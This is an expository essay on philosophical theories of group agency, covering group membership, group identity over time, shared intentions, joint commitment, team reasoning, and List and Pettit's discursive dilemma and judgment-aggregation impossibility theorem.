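An irreducible promise belongs to no single member of a group. It shows that the parts accomplish something together, which is a good reason to treat them as a unit, but it is not enough to make them an agent. A water molecule makes an irreducible promise, and so does a radio, which promises to play music although none of its resistors and transistors does. Neither the molecule nor the radio has beliefs or goals.

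A more promising ingredient is in CFEngine itself. Burgess explains that the program keeps its promises by convergence. If *q* is any state of a machine and *q*\* is the promised state, the program's operation π works like this:

π(*q*) = *q*\* and π(*q*\*) = *q*\*

The program moves the machine to the promised state from whatever state it is in, then leaves it there. This looks much more like having a goal. The bread suppliers would be similar if they found another way to get bread onto the shelves by seven whenever the miller fell ill or the van broke down. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom does not act to replace it in order to keep its promise. Convergence would not fully establish that the suppliers are an agent, because a thermostat converges too, but it would make them at least as agent-like as a thermostat. Burgess does not make convergence a condition for being a super-agent.

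Burgess's 2026 work instead approaches the question through intent, which he defines as a persistent and coherent bias in behaviour. This bias appears as a probability distribution that stays stable for much longer than a single observation. Because the definition doesn't involve minds, it applies to a flock as easily as to a bird. If enough birds keep heading south, the flock has an intent to head south, and the alignment of its members measures that intent.

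Burgess measures alignment by entropy, which is low when most agents do the same thing and high when they are evenly spread over the possibilities:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that choose option *i*. If a flock can fly in four directions, the entropy is 2 bits when the birds divide equally between them and 0 when they all fly south. Burgess has speculated that swarms act to reduce their entropy, but not to zero. He suggests that about 80 per cent of a swarm may try to stay together while the rest go off at random and discover new possibilities. If 80 per cent of the flock flies south and the others divide equally between the remaining directions, the entropy is about 1.04 bits. Burgess writes that autonomous agents may, by reducing their entropy, congeal into swarms with the characteristics of a superagent.

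Alignment alone is poor evidence of a bond, however. The weathervanes of a town all point the same way, so their entropy is close to zero, but they don't respond to one another. Burgess makes a related point about flocks. An observer who watches the birds from above and calculates their probabilities has no influence on them, so the calculation cannot explain why they fly together. The explanation must come from the signals between the birds. Each bird must be visible to its neighbours and able to sense where they are. In the language of promises, each bird offers its position and accepts the positions of others, which the weathervanes do not do.

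Burgess's definition of intent is also weaker than List's conception of a goal. A river has a persistent and coherent bias towards the sea but no representation of it. A flock that turns away from a hawk and later resumes its course is a better candidate for having a goal, though its response may be no more than the responses of its birds.

Burgess contrasts swarms, whose members are basically alike and have no leader, with teams, whose members have distinct roles and clear promises. A group can change from one to the other. His example is an economy in which businesses cooperate on a shared purpose, such as rebuilding after a war. Once that purpose no longer stands out from the others, the team turns back into a swarm of firms that each seek their own benefit, even if no firm has joined or left.

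## What makes an agent a member of a group

An employee on a year's leave is still a member of a company, but a customer who comes in every morning is not. Promise theory treats membership as a promise that a host offers and others accept, but a shop and its customers also exchange promises. Philosophers have looked for a more specific test. They also disagree about how a group is related to its members, since two different groups can have the same members, and a group can remain the same group after all its members are replaced.

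### Members and parts

A judge's hand is part of the judge, and the judge is a member of the court, but the hand has no vote and is not a member of the court. Philosophers usually take parthood to be transitive, meaning that a part of a part is also a part of the whole, but membership isn't transitive. For this reason Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, prefers to speak of collections of people rather than their sums. Alice's hand is part of the sum of Alice, Bob and Carol, but it is not a member of the collection.

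Some philosophers conclude that a judge cannot be part of a court. Hawley, in *Social Mereology*, replies that a group's members are parts of it that meet a further condition. Similarly, a dog's heart and molecules are all parts of the dog, but only the heart is an organ. It would sound peculiar to ask how many arms are parts of the US Supreme Court, but Hawley thinks "eighteen" is a better answer than "none".

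On this view, the further condition varies from group to group, and identifying it is more a legal question than a metaphysical one. The Institute of Philosophy in London admits both individuals and whole university departments. Under its rules, a professor in a member department is not automatically a member, but the Institute could have adopted the opposite rule. The word "member" can also be misleading. Hawley does not count the members of a commercial gym as parts of it, since they are just customers with contracts.

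Strohmaier (2019), in *Group Membership and Parthood*, argues that rules alone cannot make something a member. If Congress appointed stones to the Supreme Court, the stones still would not be members of a group. Contributing to the group's work is not enough either, since a hand contributes to a reading group when it holds the door open. Strohmaier concludes that a group's members are exactly those of its parts that are agents and have been appropriately designated to contribute to its functioning. This excludes stones and hands, and also a professor whom nobody has designated to contribute to an institute. Strohmaier leaves open what makes a designation appropriate, and most of the hard cases are about this question.

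### One set of judges, two committees

Even if we know exactly who the members are, we can ask whether the group is anything more than those people. The simplest view is that a group is the set of its members. A short argument shows that this cannot be right as it stands:

1. Suppose the Supreme Court is the set of justices who were serving at the end of 1994.
2. A set never gains or loses elements, so Stephen Breyer, who joined the Court in 1994, is an element of this set at all times.
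3. Breyer was not a member of the Court in 1973, when it decided *Roe v. Wade*.
4. If the Court and the set were the same thing, they could not differ in who belonged to them in 1973.

So the Court is not that set. The same argument shows that the Court is not the sum of the nine people either, provided that a sum always keeps the same parts. Hawley points out that we need not assume this, because a dog is made of cells and yet replaces them. Hawley favours another option, which is to treat objects as extended in time as well as space. The Court could then be a sum that includes Breyer's years as a justice but not his earlier life.

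Someone who thinks groups are sets can say instead that "the Supreme Court" refers to different sets at different times, just as "the Chief Justice" refers to different people. In 2004 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano posed a puzzle for this view. Suppose the Senate appoints all nine justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. The Court and the committee then have the same members, so on this view they are the same set. But the Court can be in session when the committee is not, and only the Court has the power to interpret the constitution.

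Uzquiano objects to the suggestion that the set is in session *as* the Court and not *as* the committee. If the Court and the committee are identical, he argues, then the committee is also in session as the Court, which it has no power to be.

López de Sa (2007), in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice*, thinks this reasoning also supports false conclusions. If the committee elected the Chief Justice as its head, the Chief Justice and the head of the committee would have different powers and chair different sessions. By Uzquiano's reasoning, they would then be two different things, and neither could simply be the person who holds both offices. Hawley makes a similar point about Boris Johnson, who for a time was both Mayor of London and a member of parliament. He was one person, even though the two roles could conflict.

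This reply is good for counting material objects but less convincing for counting agents. Johnson managed both roles with one mind, but the nine judges could use different voting rules in their two roles and reach different conclusions. For example, the committee might find the Court's policy on gifts improper while the Court officially maintains that it is proper. It would be hard to predict what a single agent with both views would do next, but modeling the judges as two agents avoids this difficulty. So it seems that the same nine people can form two super-agents, and we cannot tell from a list of members which one we are dealing with.

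### Structures and embodiments

If the Court and the committee have the same members, they must differ in how those members are related. Ritchie (2013), in *What are groups?*, therefore holds that groups are realisations of structures. A structure is a network of positions, or nodes, connected by relations such as "reports to" or "presides over". The group exists when suitable people occupy the nodes and stand in those relations.

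Many different agents could usually occupy a given node, but Lasagni (2022) emphasises in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* that some nodes may require a particular person. For example, the band Florence and the Machine has changed its musicians several times, but it probably could not replace Florence Welch.

Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, explains groups by the same two operations that he uses for cars and other material things. A rigid embodiment is some objects standing in a relation. If nine judges *J*₁ to *J*₉ stand in the relation *R* of serving together as the Court, the embodiment is

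⟨*J*₁, *J*₂, …, *J*₉ / *R*⟩

If *J*₁₀ replaces *J*₉, this becomes a different rigid embodiment:

⟨*J*₁, *J*₂, …, *J*₈, *J*₁₀ / *R*⟩

The Court itself is a variable embodiment, written /*F*/, where *F* is a principle that picks out a rigid embodiment at each time. This explains how the Court can change its members. It also solves the puzzle of the two committees, because the ethics committee consists of the same nine judges standing in a different relation.

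A group can also have parts that are not members. Fine takes All Souls College in Oxford to consist of its fellows and its building. If all the fellows go on holiday to Corsica, the college stays in Oxford, because only the building determines its location. A sports team's location, by contrast, depends on where its members are.

Uzquiano's later view, in *Groups*, is that a group at any given time is just its members meeting some complex condition. A queue, for instance, is just some people in a certain spatial arrangement. Pagano (2023) reports that most philosophers take a group to be fundamentally one thing, while Uzquiano and a few others take it to be many.

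Neither approach identifies which groups are agents. A queue has a structure but no goals of its own. Even the dentist, the goalkeeper and the piano tuner are related by being on the same list, and we can write that relation after the slash in Fine's notation.

### When everyone has been replaced

Suppose one of a court's nine original judges retires and is replaced each year. After nine years none of the original judges is left, but lawyers still cite the court's old rulings as its own. An obvious explanation is that the court's structure has stayed the same. Ritchie originally held that a group must keep the same structure to persist, though her later work allows structures to change. Fine objects that a company may survive a complete reorganisation, and a country may survive a change in its system of government after a revolution. He also imagines a society called The Inconstants, whose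 policy is to change its structure radically every year and which would cease to exist if its structure stayed the same.

Lasagni answers that the facts that establish a structure, such as a charter or an agreement, also determine how much it can vary. Italy reduced its parliament from 945 members to 600 in a way its constitution allowed, so it is still the same parliament. A committee that switches from majority voting to unanimity remains the same committee if its charter permits both. If the charter forbids unanimity, Lasagni holds that the switch results in a different committee.

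That last result is hard to accept. It would be more natural to say that the same committee had broken its own rules. Otherwise a committee could escape responsibility for its past decisions by violating its charter.

A charter also can't be the whole explanation, since two towns might adopt identical charters for their library committees. The two committees are distinguished by their histories. Epstein describes street musicians who play from ten until two on a Monday, and others who play at the same address and hours on the Tuesday. He treats these as two groups because a group of this kind ends when the music stops for more than a few minutes. On this account, they would be two groups even if the same people played on both days. By contrast, a faculty committee at Tufts University remains one group as long as an unbroken series of elections and rotations connects its current members to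 its founding, even if all its members have changed.

It is less clear whether a group still exists if all its members leave at once. Epstein has suggested that the Supreme Court might exist without any members. *There Are no Empty Groups*, another 2019 work by Strohmaier, compares this with the US presidency. If a president dies, the office continues, but there is no president until someone else takes it. Likewise, if all nine justices resigned, the court's role would remain, but no court would fill it. On either view, nobody could decide an appeal until new justices arrived.

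The identity of an organised group thus seems to lie largely in its history and its rules of succession, which connect one set of members to the next. They allow a company to owe a debt that none of its present staff incurred. But surviving turnover does not make something an agent. The Thames, which Strohmaier also analyses as a variable embodiment, remains the same river while its water continually changes.

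### Enrolment, acceptance and authorisation

There are several ways to decide who a group's members are. Under an enrolment test, people are members if the group's rules, or whoever has authority over the group, list them as members. Under an acceptance test, they are members if they have adopted the group's aims. Under an authorisation test, they are members if they have accepted the group's claim to speak and act for them in some matters.

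Christian List and Philip Pettit distinguish authorising members, who do this, from active members, who carry out the group's actions. The same person can be both. Groups also vary in how many people they authorise to act for them. Shussett reports that List and Pettit's examples range from a terrorist cell, which authorises many people, to a dictatorship, which authorises one.

The tests often disagree:

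| | Enrolled? | Accepts the aims? | Authorises the group? | Acts for the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant conscript | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shareholder | Yes | Perhaps only profit | Yes, by electing a board | Usually not |
| Outside contractor | No | Perhaps | No | Sometimes |
| Unwitting member | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Member of two rival groups | In both | Not fully in both | In separate matters | In both |

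A conscript who hates the war still drives the army's trucks, so if we counted only soldiers who accepted the war's aims, we might leave out most of the army and badly mispredict what the army could do. Epstein raises a similar objection to Ritchie's view that people choose to belong to organised groups. A slave plantation is highly organised, but the enslaved workers have no choice about belonging to it.

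A company's shareholders authorise a board to run it with their money, but most of them do nothing in its name. We can ignore them when asking who makes the company's products, but not when asking who can replace its directors.

Authorisation has a direction. When a company hires an outside lawyer to sign an agreement on its behalf, the lawyer acts in the company's name because the company has authorised the lawyer, not the other way round. If acting for a group were enough for membership, hiring a lawyer to negotiate for a club would make the lawyer a member of the club.

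A courier might deliver parcels for a smuggling ring while believing they are ordinary. The ring lists the courier in its books and relies on the deliveries. Shussett notes that members of a large group may not know of one another's existence, but this courier doesn't know the group exists. Epstein allows for such cases, citing the sociologist Robert Merton's work on groups in which people play a part without knowing it. Police trying to predict the ring's next shipment should include the courier in their model of it, but a court deciding who is to blame has good reason to leave the courier out.

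The last case is a union official who also sits on a company's board during a pay dispute. The official can let the union speak for its members on pay and the company speak for its directors on products, but the two groups can't both speak for the official on pay. The official also can't fully adopt both the union's aim of raising wages and the company's aim of holding them down. Yet the official may do both jobs competently. If we count whole people as members, the union and the company overlap. It may be better to count only what people do in each role, so that the official's vote in the boardroom belongs to the company and their vote at the union meeting belongs to the union.

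### Agents without members, and members without an agent

Membership does not seem to be necessary for a super-agent. Ants do not enrol in their colony, accept its aims or authorise it to act for them, but the colony is still a plausible candidate for an agent. Strohmaier mentions that someone who wanted to count a colony as a group might have to treat scents as designating its members. One could also reply that a forager belongs to the colony by its role. But nobody assigns the forager its role. We identify the role by what foraging does for the colony, so we must pick out the colony before we can say which ants are its members.

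Membership isn't sufficient either. Imagine a fan club with a thousand registered fans. They all want a band to reunite, and when they joined, they agreed that the club could speak for them on the subject. But the club has never chosen a spokesperson or adopted a procedure for making decisions, and each fan just listens to the old records at home. The fans pass the tests of enrolment, acceptance and authorisation, yet they have made no joint commitment to do anything, and the club has never formed a view or acted.

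## Acting together: shared intentions and joint commitments

The fans would not be acting together just because they did the same thing at the same time. The philosopher John Searle, in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), imagines people sitting around a park. When it starts to rain, they all run to a shelter in the middle, and each would do so whatever the others did. Now suppose the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography requires them all to converge on the shelter. The dancers might make exactly the same movements as the people running from the rain, but only the dancers are acting together.

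Coordination doesn't separate the two cases, since people running from the rain also try not to collide. Both groups have an entropy of zero on Burgess's measure of alignment, because everyone chooses the same destination. Ludwig (2007) infers in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* that the difference must lie in the participants' intentions and perhaps their other attitudes.

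It is harder to say which intentions matter. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill 2016) describes two strangers who each decide to paint a large bridge red. They start at opposite ends and don't learn of each other until they meet in the middle. Both aimed to make the bridge red, but they didn't paint it together as two friends might have. Acting together may require each person to intend that the two of them do it, but that doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose two gangsters draw guns on each other at the same moment and each says "Let's walk!" Each intends that they walk together, and they do, yet this is very different from two friends going for a walk. A good account of acting together should explain this difference.

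### Searle's we-intentions

Searle answers that each dancer has a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we intend to do this". A dancer's own intention to run depends on it, since the dancer runs as part of what they are all doing. Searle holds that we-intentions cannot be analysed as ordinary individual intentions plus beliefs about what the others intend.

One of Searle's arguments is a counterexample to a proposal by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. They proposed, roughly, that people have the right kind of intention if they intend to do their part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the group's members mutually believe this. Searle imagines a class of business-school graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that everyone's selfishness benefits humanity. Each sets out to get rich and thereby do their part in helping humanity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia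 of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains, the graduates seem to satisfy the proposal, but they aren't cooperating. Requiring that they intend to do their part in a shared activity would be circular, because the analysis is supposed to explain shared activity.

Despite its name, a we-intention belongs to one person. Searle thinks that society consists of nothing but individuals, so there is no group mind to have it. He also thinks that people can have a we-intention while being badly mistaken about what is going on. For example, you might believe that you and a stranger are pushing a stalled car when the stranger is only leaning on it to stretch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate accept some version of the claims that collective intentions don't reduce to individual ones and that only individuals have them.

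The stalled car example shows that one person's we-intention is not enough for acting together. Even two people with we-intentions may not share one, for example if you intend that we go to the beach this afternoon and I intend that we work in the library. Searle doesn't specify how different people's intentions must fit together. We also learn little from his account about the gangsters, except that they lack a state he takes to be primitive.

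### Bratman's interlocking plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary intentions are enough if they connect people's plans in the right way. Individuals already organise their lives with partial plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month still has to buy a ticket, and can't also book a trip to Paris for the same dates. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, extends this to two people. They share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

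1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together, where "together" need mean no more than being on the same plane.
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention that it happen.
3. Each intends that it happen through sub-plans that mesh, and through each responding to the other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
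5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

They act together when these intentions work as they should and lead to the trip.

Sub-plans mesh if they can all be carried out together. If you plan to paint our house green all over and I plan to paint it purple all over, our sub-plans don't mesh, even though we both intend that we paint it. Our reasons can differ more freely. You might want a prettier house, while I want to sell it for more.

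The second condition rules out the gangster case. If I intend that we go to Boston by way of your intention that we go, I can't consistently plan to take you there in the boot of my car. The fourth condition helps with a puzzle David Velleman raised. It seems that I can intend only what is up to me, and whether *we* go to Boston is not up to me alone. Bratman replies that if I know your intention will last as long as mine, I can be confident that we will go if I keep intending it.

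Bratman presents the conditions as sufficient for acting together but does not claim that they are necessary. His account therefore allows that young children may act together before they can form intentions about one another's intentions, as they seem to do when they play.

Butterfill doubts that Bratman's conditions are even sufficient. Ayesha and Beatrice are in a moving car, each with one hand cuffed to the wheel, and neither is strong enough to steer alone. Ayesha wants them both to die and plans to force Beatrice at gunpoint to help drive off a cliff. After a jolt throws the gun out of reach, Ayesha realises that Beatrice also intends that they drive off the cliff, so she relies on that intention instead. Beatrice thinks the same way about Ayesha, and all of this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They seem to meet the conditions,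 but each uses the other's intention in place of a gun. The friends in the film *Thelma and Louise*, who decide to escape the police by driving off a cliff, are a much better example of acting together.

Butterfill admits that a defender of Bratman could insist that Ayesha and Beatrice do act together. Both cars do go over the edge. But a difference would probably appear if Beatrice began to waver and the gun slid back within Ayesha's reach.

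### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert objects that accounts like Bratman's leave out what people who act together owe each other. In *Walking Together* (1990), she describes Jack and Sue, who are out for a walk when Jack carelessly draws ahead. Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Suppose instead that each merely had the personal goal of walking beside the other, and that this was common knowledge. Jack would then be foolish to draw ahead, but Sue would have no special standing to complain.

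The missing element, in Gilbert's view, is a joint commitment. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, sets out the account in three steps:

1. In the basic case, people become jointly committed when they openly express their readiness for this to happen, under common knowledge.
2. A goal is their collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means that through their several actions they are to emulate a single endorser of that goal.
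3. They act together if and only if each acts in light of this joint commitment, in order to promote the goal.

People can express readiness for a joint commitment in an exchange as brief as "Shall we go to the library?" and "Sure." In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) gives a case without any agreement. Someone tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details.

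A joint commitment gives each party the standing to demand that the others do their part and to rebuke them if they don't. No party can cancel the commitment alone. If José is walking to the bank with Marta, he needs her agreement to call off the walk and go home. People can make a joint activity easier to leave, as when Patty and Fred meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both.

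The gangsters lack a joint commitment if each is only giving orders to the other. But Gilbert allows that people can enter a joint commitment under coercion, so if both gangsters openly agree to walk because of the guns, they may be acting together. Bratman's second condition rules out physical force in carrying out the plan, whereas Gilbert's account is mainly about what the parties owe each other once the plan is in place.

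Bratman objects that the obligations are not essential. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insist that they have no obligations to one another. They can still play beautifully, because their plans mesh and they are very skilled. He also asks how people could owe one another help with something immoral, such as torture. Gilbert replies that the obligations are not moral ones. Two torturers would have the standing to make demands of each other, though they ought not to make them or comply with them.

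In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, a reply to Gilbert, Bratman maintains that we can build shared intention from individual planning, without an irreducible joint commitment. The quartet example supports him. If a cellist walked out halfway through a concert, the others would probably feel wronged, but an ordinary moral principle against disappointing expectations one has deliberately created could explain that. Other critics find Gilbert's requirement of consent too strict. Some also suspect that her account is circular, because expressing readiness to one another already looks like something people do together.

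### Joint persistent goals

Computer scientists who design cooperating programs need to specify what a program should do if it discovers that the team's task is finished or hopeless. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, hold that a team must be aware of the status of the group effort as a whole and care about it. They define joint commitment in a formal language of belief, action and time. The central notion is the joint persistent goal. Two agents have one to achieve *p*, relative to a reason *q*, if:

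1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
3. Each keeps *p* as a weak goal, and they mutually believe this, until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is still trying to achieve *p*, or if it has privately discovered that *p* is done, impossible or no longer worth doing and aims to make this mutually believed.

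Suppose two neighbours split up to look for a lost dog. Whoever finds it must tell the other to stop looking. Likewise, if the strangers on the beach are a team, whoever pulls the swimmer out should let the person fetching the rope know. Someone who reaches Searle's shelter first has no such reason to tell the people still running.

On this account, unlike Gilbert's, José could end the walk without Marta's permission by convincing her that the bank had closed for the day, since they would then mutually believe that the goal was out of reach. Changing his mind alone would not release him, unless his continued interest was part of the reason *q*.

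### What should we do?

Theorists of team reasoning, including Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold, look at how people arrive at such intentions in the first place. Their main example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players, who cannot communicate, each choose High or Low. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's:

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
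|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Obviously both players should choose High, but orthodox game theory doesn't recommend it, as Blomberg (2021) explains in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*. Under the theory, each player should choose the best response to what they expect the other to do. That is High if they expect High, which earns 2 instead of 0, and Low if they expect Low, which earns 1 instead of 0.

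If you think the other player will choose High with probability *p*, then High is worth 2*p* to you on average and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better when *p* is more than 1/3. But the other player is reasoning in the same way, and will choose High only if they think you are likely enough to do so. Each player's expectation depends on the other's, and this reasoning doesn't determine what either should expect. If both players expect Low, both will choose Low, and neither can do better by switching alone.

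If each player knows that the other is also working out what to do, neither has grounds for treating the other's choice as a coin toss, with *p* equal to 1/2. That assumption would make High worth 1 and Low only 1/2.

A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" The pair has four options, one for each combination of choices. If we score each by the players' average payoff, both choosing High scores 2, both choosing Low scores 1, and the two mismatches score 0. The best option is for both to choose High, so each player does their part in it. A team reasoner can find this option without predicting the other player's choice, because each option includes both players' choices.

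People solve problems like Hi-Lo easily, which is some evidence that they reason this way. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie proposes that people share an intention if each uses team reasoning to form the intention to do their part. Team reasoning is risky, however, because a team reasoner whose partner insists on choosing Low gets nothing. *Simulation of Group Agency* reports that team reasoning can survive in simulated populations under favourable conditions, such as a large enough share of coordination games, but that its success depends on how many other kinds of reasoner there are and how able they are.

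### The case for a plural subject

None of this shows that people who act together form an agent. Gilbert comes closest to saying that they do. In *Walking Together*, she holds that Jack and Sue become the "plural subject" of the goal of walking side by side. Each offers their will to a pool of wills dedicated, as one, to that goal. Their wills become bound simultaneously, so neither person is committed before the other.

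The best argument for taking this literally comes from a case where no member personally wants the group's goal. Suppose Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but each has secretly decided not to get there. Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway, and José plans to complain about his knee. In Gilbert's view, getting to the bank is still their collective goal. That goal also helps explain their behaviour, since each has a reason to keep walking while the commitment stands. If a goal must belong to someone, and this one belongs to neither Marta nor José, it seems to belong to the two of them together.

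Gilbert compares this gap between a group and its members to the one between Jill and her toe. Jill can believe that it is raining even though her toe does not, because she and her toe are different things. In *Of Human Bonding*, Thalos and Andreou (2009) argue that bonding changes individuals' behaviour in ways that help form a larger entity, which coordinates them. They also argue that some of these entities are agents, even when their components are agents too.

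Still, the argument about the bank concludes too quickly that a collective goal must belong to a new agent. Under Gilbert's definition, the parties must emulate a single endorser of the goal, but they can do that without becoming one. We can also explain why Marta keeps walking by citing the pair's commitments as well as their private wishes, without positing a third agent. She believes that she and José are committed to reaching the bank, and that he could rightly rebuke her for stopping.

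### Acting together without a further agent

Belonging to a larger agent is also a poor explanation of what participants in a joint action have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics student who is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. The student may be part of the country's effort without caring about the race. Someone painting a house with a friend, by contrast, is committed to getting it painted. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* draws a similar distinction. Joint action involves no separate group entity, and the participants' attitudes are similar enough to unify what they do, whereas a group agent's attitudes may be entirely different from those of its members.

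Butterfill suggests that the unity of a joint action can come from planning inside each person's head. Suppose you and I have to get a table through a narrow doorway. I could plan my movements around what I know of your plan, as in Bratman's account. Or each of us could work out how two people should move the table, and then do our own share. Butterfill calls this parallel planning. He proposes that we exercise collective agency if:

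1. We each intend that we move the table.
2. We each pursue this intention through parallel planning.
3. Our plans match, predictably and not by accident.

This excludes the gangsters. If I have planned your steps as well as mine, forcing you to take them at gunpoint would be almost like pointing a gun at myself to make myself carry out my own plan. It also excludes Ayesha and Beatrice, who each treat the other's intention as a fact to exploit.

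One difficulty is that I can't knowingly intend your actions as if they were mine. Butterfill responds by appealing to the motor system. The representations that guide a person's own reaching and grasping also occur when the person watches someone else do the same, so they can concern another's movements without any confusion about whose they are. Some evidence suggests that people acting together represent the whole action as well as their separate parts. This account suits moving a table better than planning a trip to Boston. But if it is right, matching plans in two individuals can explain what might otherwise have been attributed to a single group planner.

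Blomberg raises a different problem for accounts on which cooperation consists in people thinking of themselves as parts of one agent. He finds this idea in theories of team reasoning and, if "body" just means "agent", in Gilbert's talk of acting as a body. But an agent's parts can treat one another brutally. A dictator might let cabinet officials fight to the death to settle the state's policy, and the state would still have a policy and act on it.

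The same could happen on a small scale. Suppose you and I both think of ourselves as parts of one table-moving agent. I conclude that it would do best if we walked one behind the other, while you conclude that we should walk side by side. Either of us could shove the other into position for the good of the imagined agent. Team reasoning seems to exclude this only because theorists usually assume that both people rank the outcomes the same way and know it. Gilbert's account has a similar gap, since Jane could carry a struggling Hilda up a mountain and the two would still resemble a single hiker fairly closely.

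Blomberg's remedy is for people to think of themselves as parts of a properly functioning body. The parts of such a body don't work at cross-purposes, so each person assumes a common standard for what would be best. The qualifier "properly functioning" is needed because one part of a body can force another, as when a caver has to use one arm to force the other through a tight gap. Blomberg concedes that the remedy works less neatly for team reasoning. I could still carry out my intention to do my part if I shoved you against a broken oven door to save our dinner, wrongly assuming that you share my priorities.

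If Blomberg is right, cooperation is neither necessary nor sufficient for group agency. The dictator's state may be an agent although its parts don't cooperate, and two friends can cooperate in moving a table without forming a third agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit accordingly require a group agent to have an organised set of attitudes of its own, while Ludwig thinks we can understand collective action without appealing to group agents. As a pair, Marta and José have only one goal and no settled way of adopting another. If they find the bank closed, the pair has no further goal until they talk it over.

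## Groups that form their own judgements

When a company's bank is closed, it is someone's job to choose another, and rules determine whether that choice counts as the company's. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French based a theory of corporate agency on such rules, which he called the corporation's internal decision structure. Organisational rules establish who has authority over whom, and recognition rules establish when a decision is the corporation's own. That depends on both the procedure used to make the decision and whether it carries out the corporation's general policy.

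Suppose a brewery's three directors vote to buy a barley farm. One wants to help a cousin who is selling it, another wants the meeting to end, and the third hopes the purchase will embarrass the chair. But the brewery has long had a policy of securing its own barley. On French's account, the brewery bought the farm for the barley, though none of the directors voted for that reason.

A sceptic could reply that this is only a convention for talking about what three directors did. French explains how a corporation's reasons can differ from its directors' reasons, but not why a corporation would need views of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that it needs them, at least if it has to answer several connected questions.

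### Attitudes that fit together

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit hold groups to the same standard that List applies to the cat by the fridge. They also say a group agent must be at least minimally rational, which means its beliefs should respond to the facts, its attitudes should be consistent with one another, and its actions should follow from its attitudes.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table. It has to detect each bottle and adjust its movements to the bottle's size and position. It is still an agent if it sometimes misjudges a position in bad light or knocks a bottle to the floor. In Pettit's view, a sunflower that turns with the sun is not an agent, because it copes with so little variation.

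The strangers who rescue a swimmer also fall short of being one agent. Pettit asks what a group like this would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been hiking and found a child on a crumbling cliff edge. We can guess what such helpful people would do, but we can't work it out from how the group is organised. They have a plan for one rescue but no procedure for making further plans. A company has such procedures, which keep working when its staff change.

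An obvious way for a group to form judgements is to vote on every question and adopt the majority's answer. Thomas Hobbes thought that a majority vote could guide a group much as a single ruler could. But majority voting can leave the group with attitudes that no agent could act on.

### Three judges and two premises

In the case of the three judges, the defendant is by law liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges' opinions are as follows:

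| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because different pairs of judges form the majorities on the two premises, and only judge 3 belongs to both.

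Legal scholars, who noticed the problem first, call it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general form the discursive dilemma, because any group that answers connected questions can face it. The problem can arise even when the group answers the questions at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, the majority's answer may conflict with the two earlier ones.

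### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered every possible rule for turning members' judgements into group judgements, and asked whether any could meet four requirements:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of opinions the members might have, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which opinions. If two judges swapped all their opinions, the court's judgements would stay the same.
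- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on how the members answer that question, and it depends on their answers in the same way for every question.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgements are complete (it accepts every proposition at issue or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any proposition at issue that follows from others it accepts).

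No rule meets all four if at least two people have to judge two separate propositions and their conjunction. A companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), compares the theorem with older results about combining people's preferences.

The case of the three judges shows why the requirements clash. Let *P* be the proposition that there was a valid contract and *Q* the proposition that there was a breach. The defendant is liable if both are true. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept "not both *P* and *Q*". The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none.

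1. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*" as well, which contradicts "not both *P* and *Q*".
2. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", since it has not accepted the negation. But *P* follows from "*P* and *Q*", so the court has to accept *P* after all.

For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both *P* and *Q* and the other accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so they still have equal support. With an even number of judges, if half accept "*P* and *Q*" and half reject it, the court must accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

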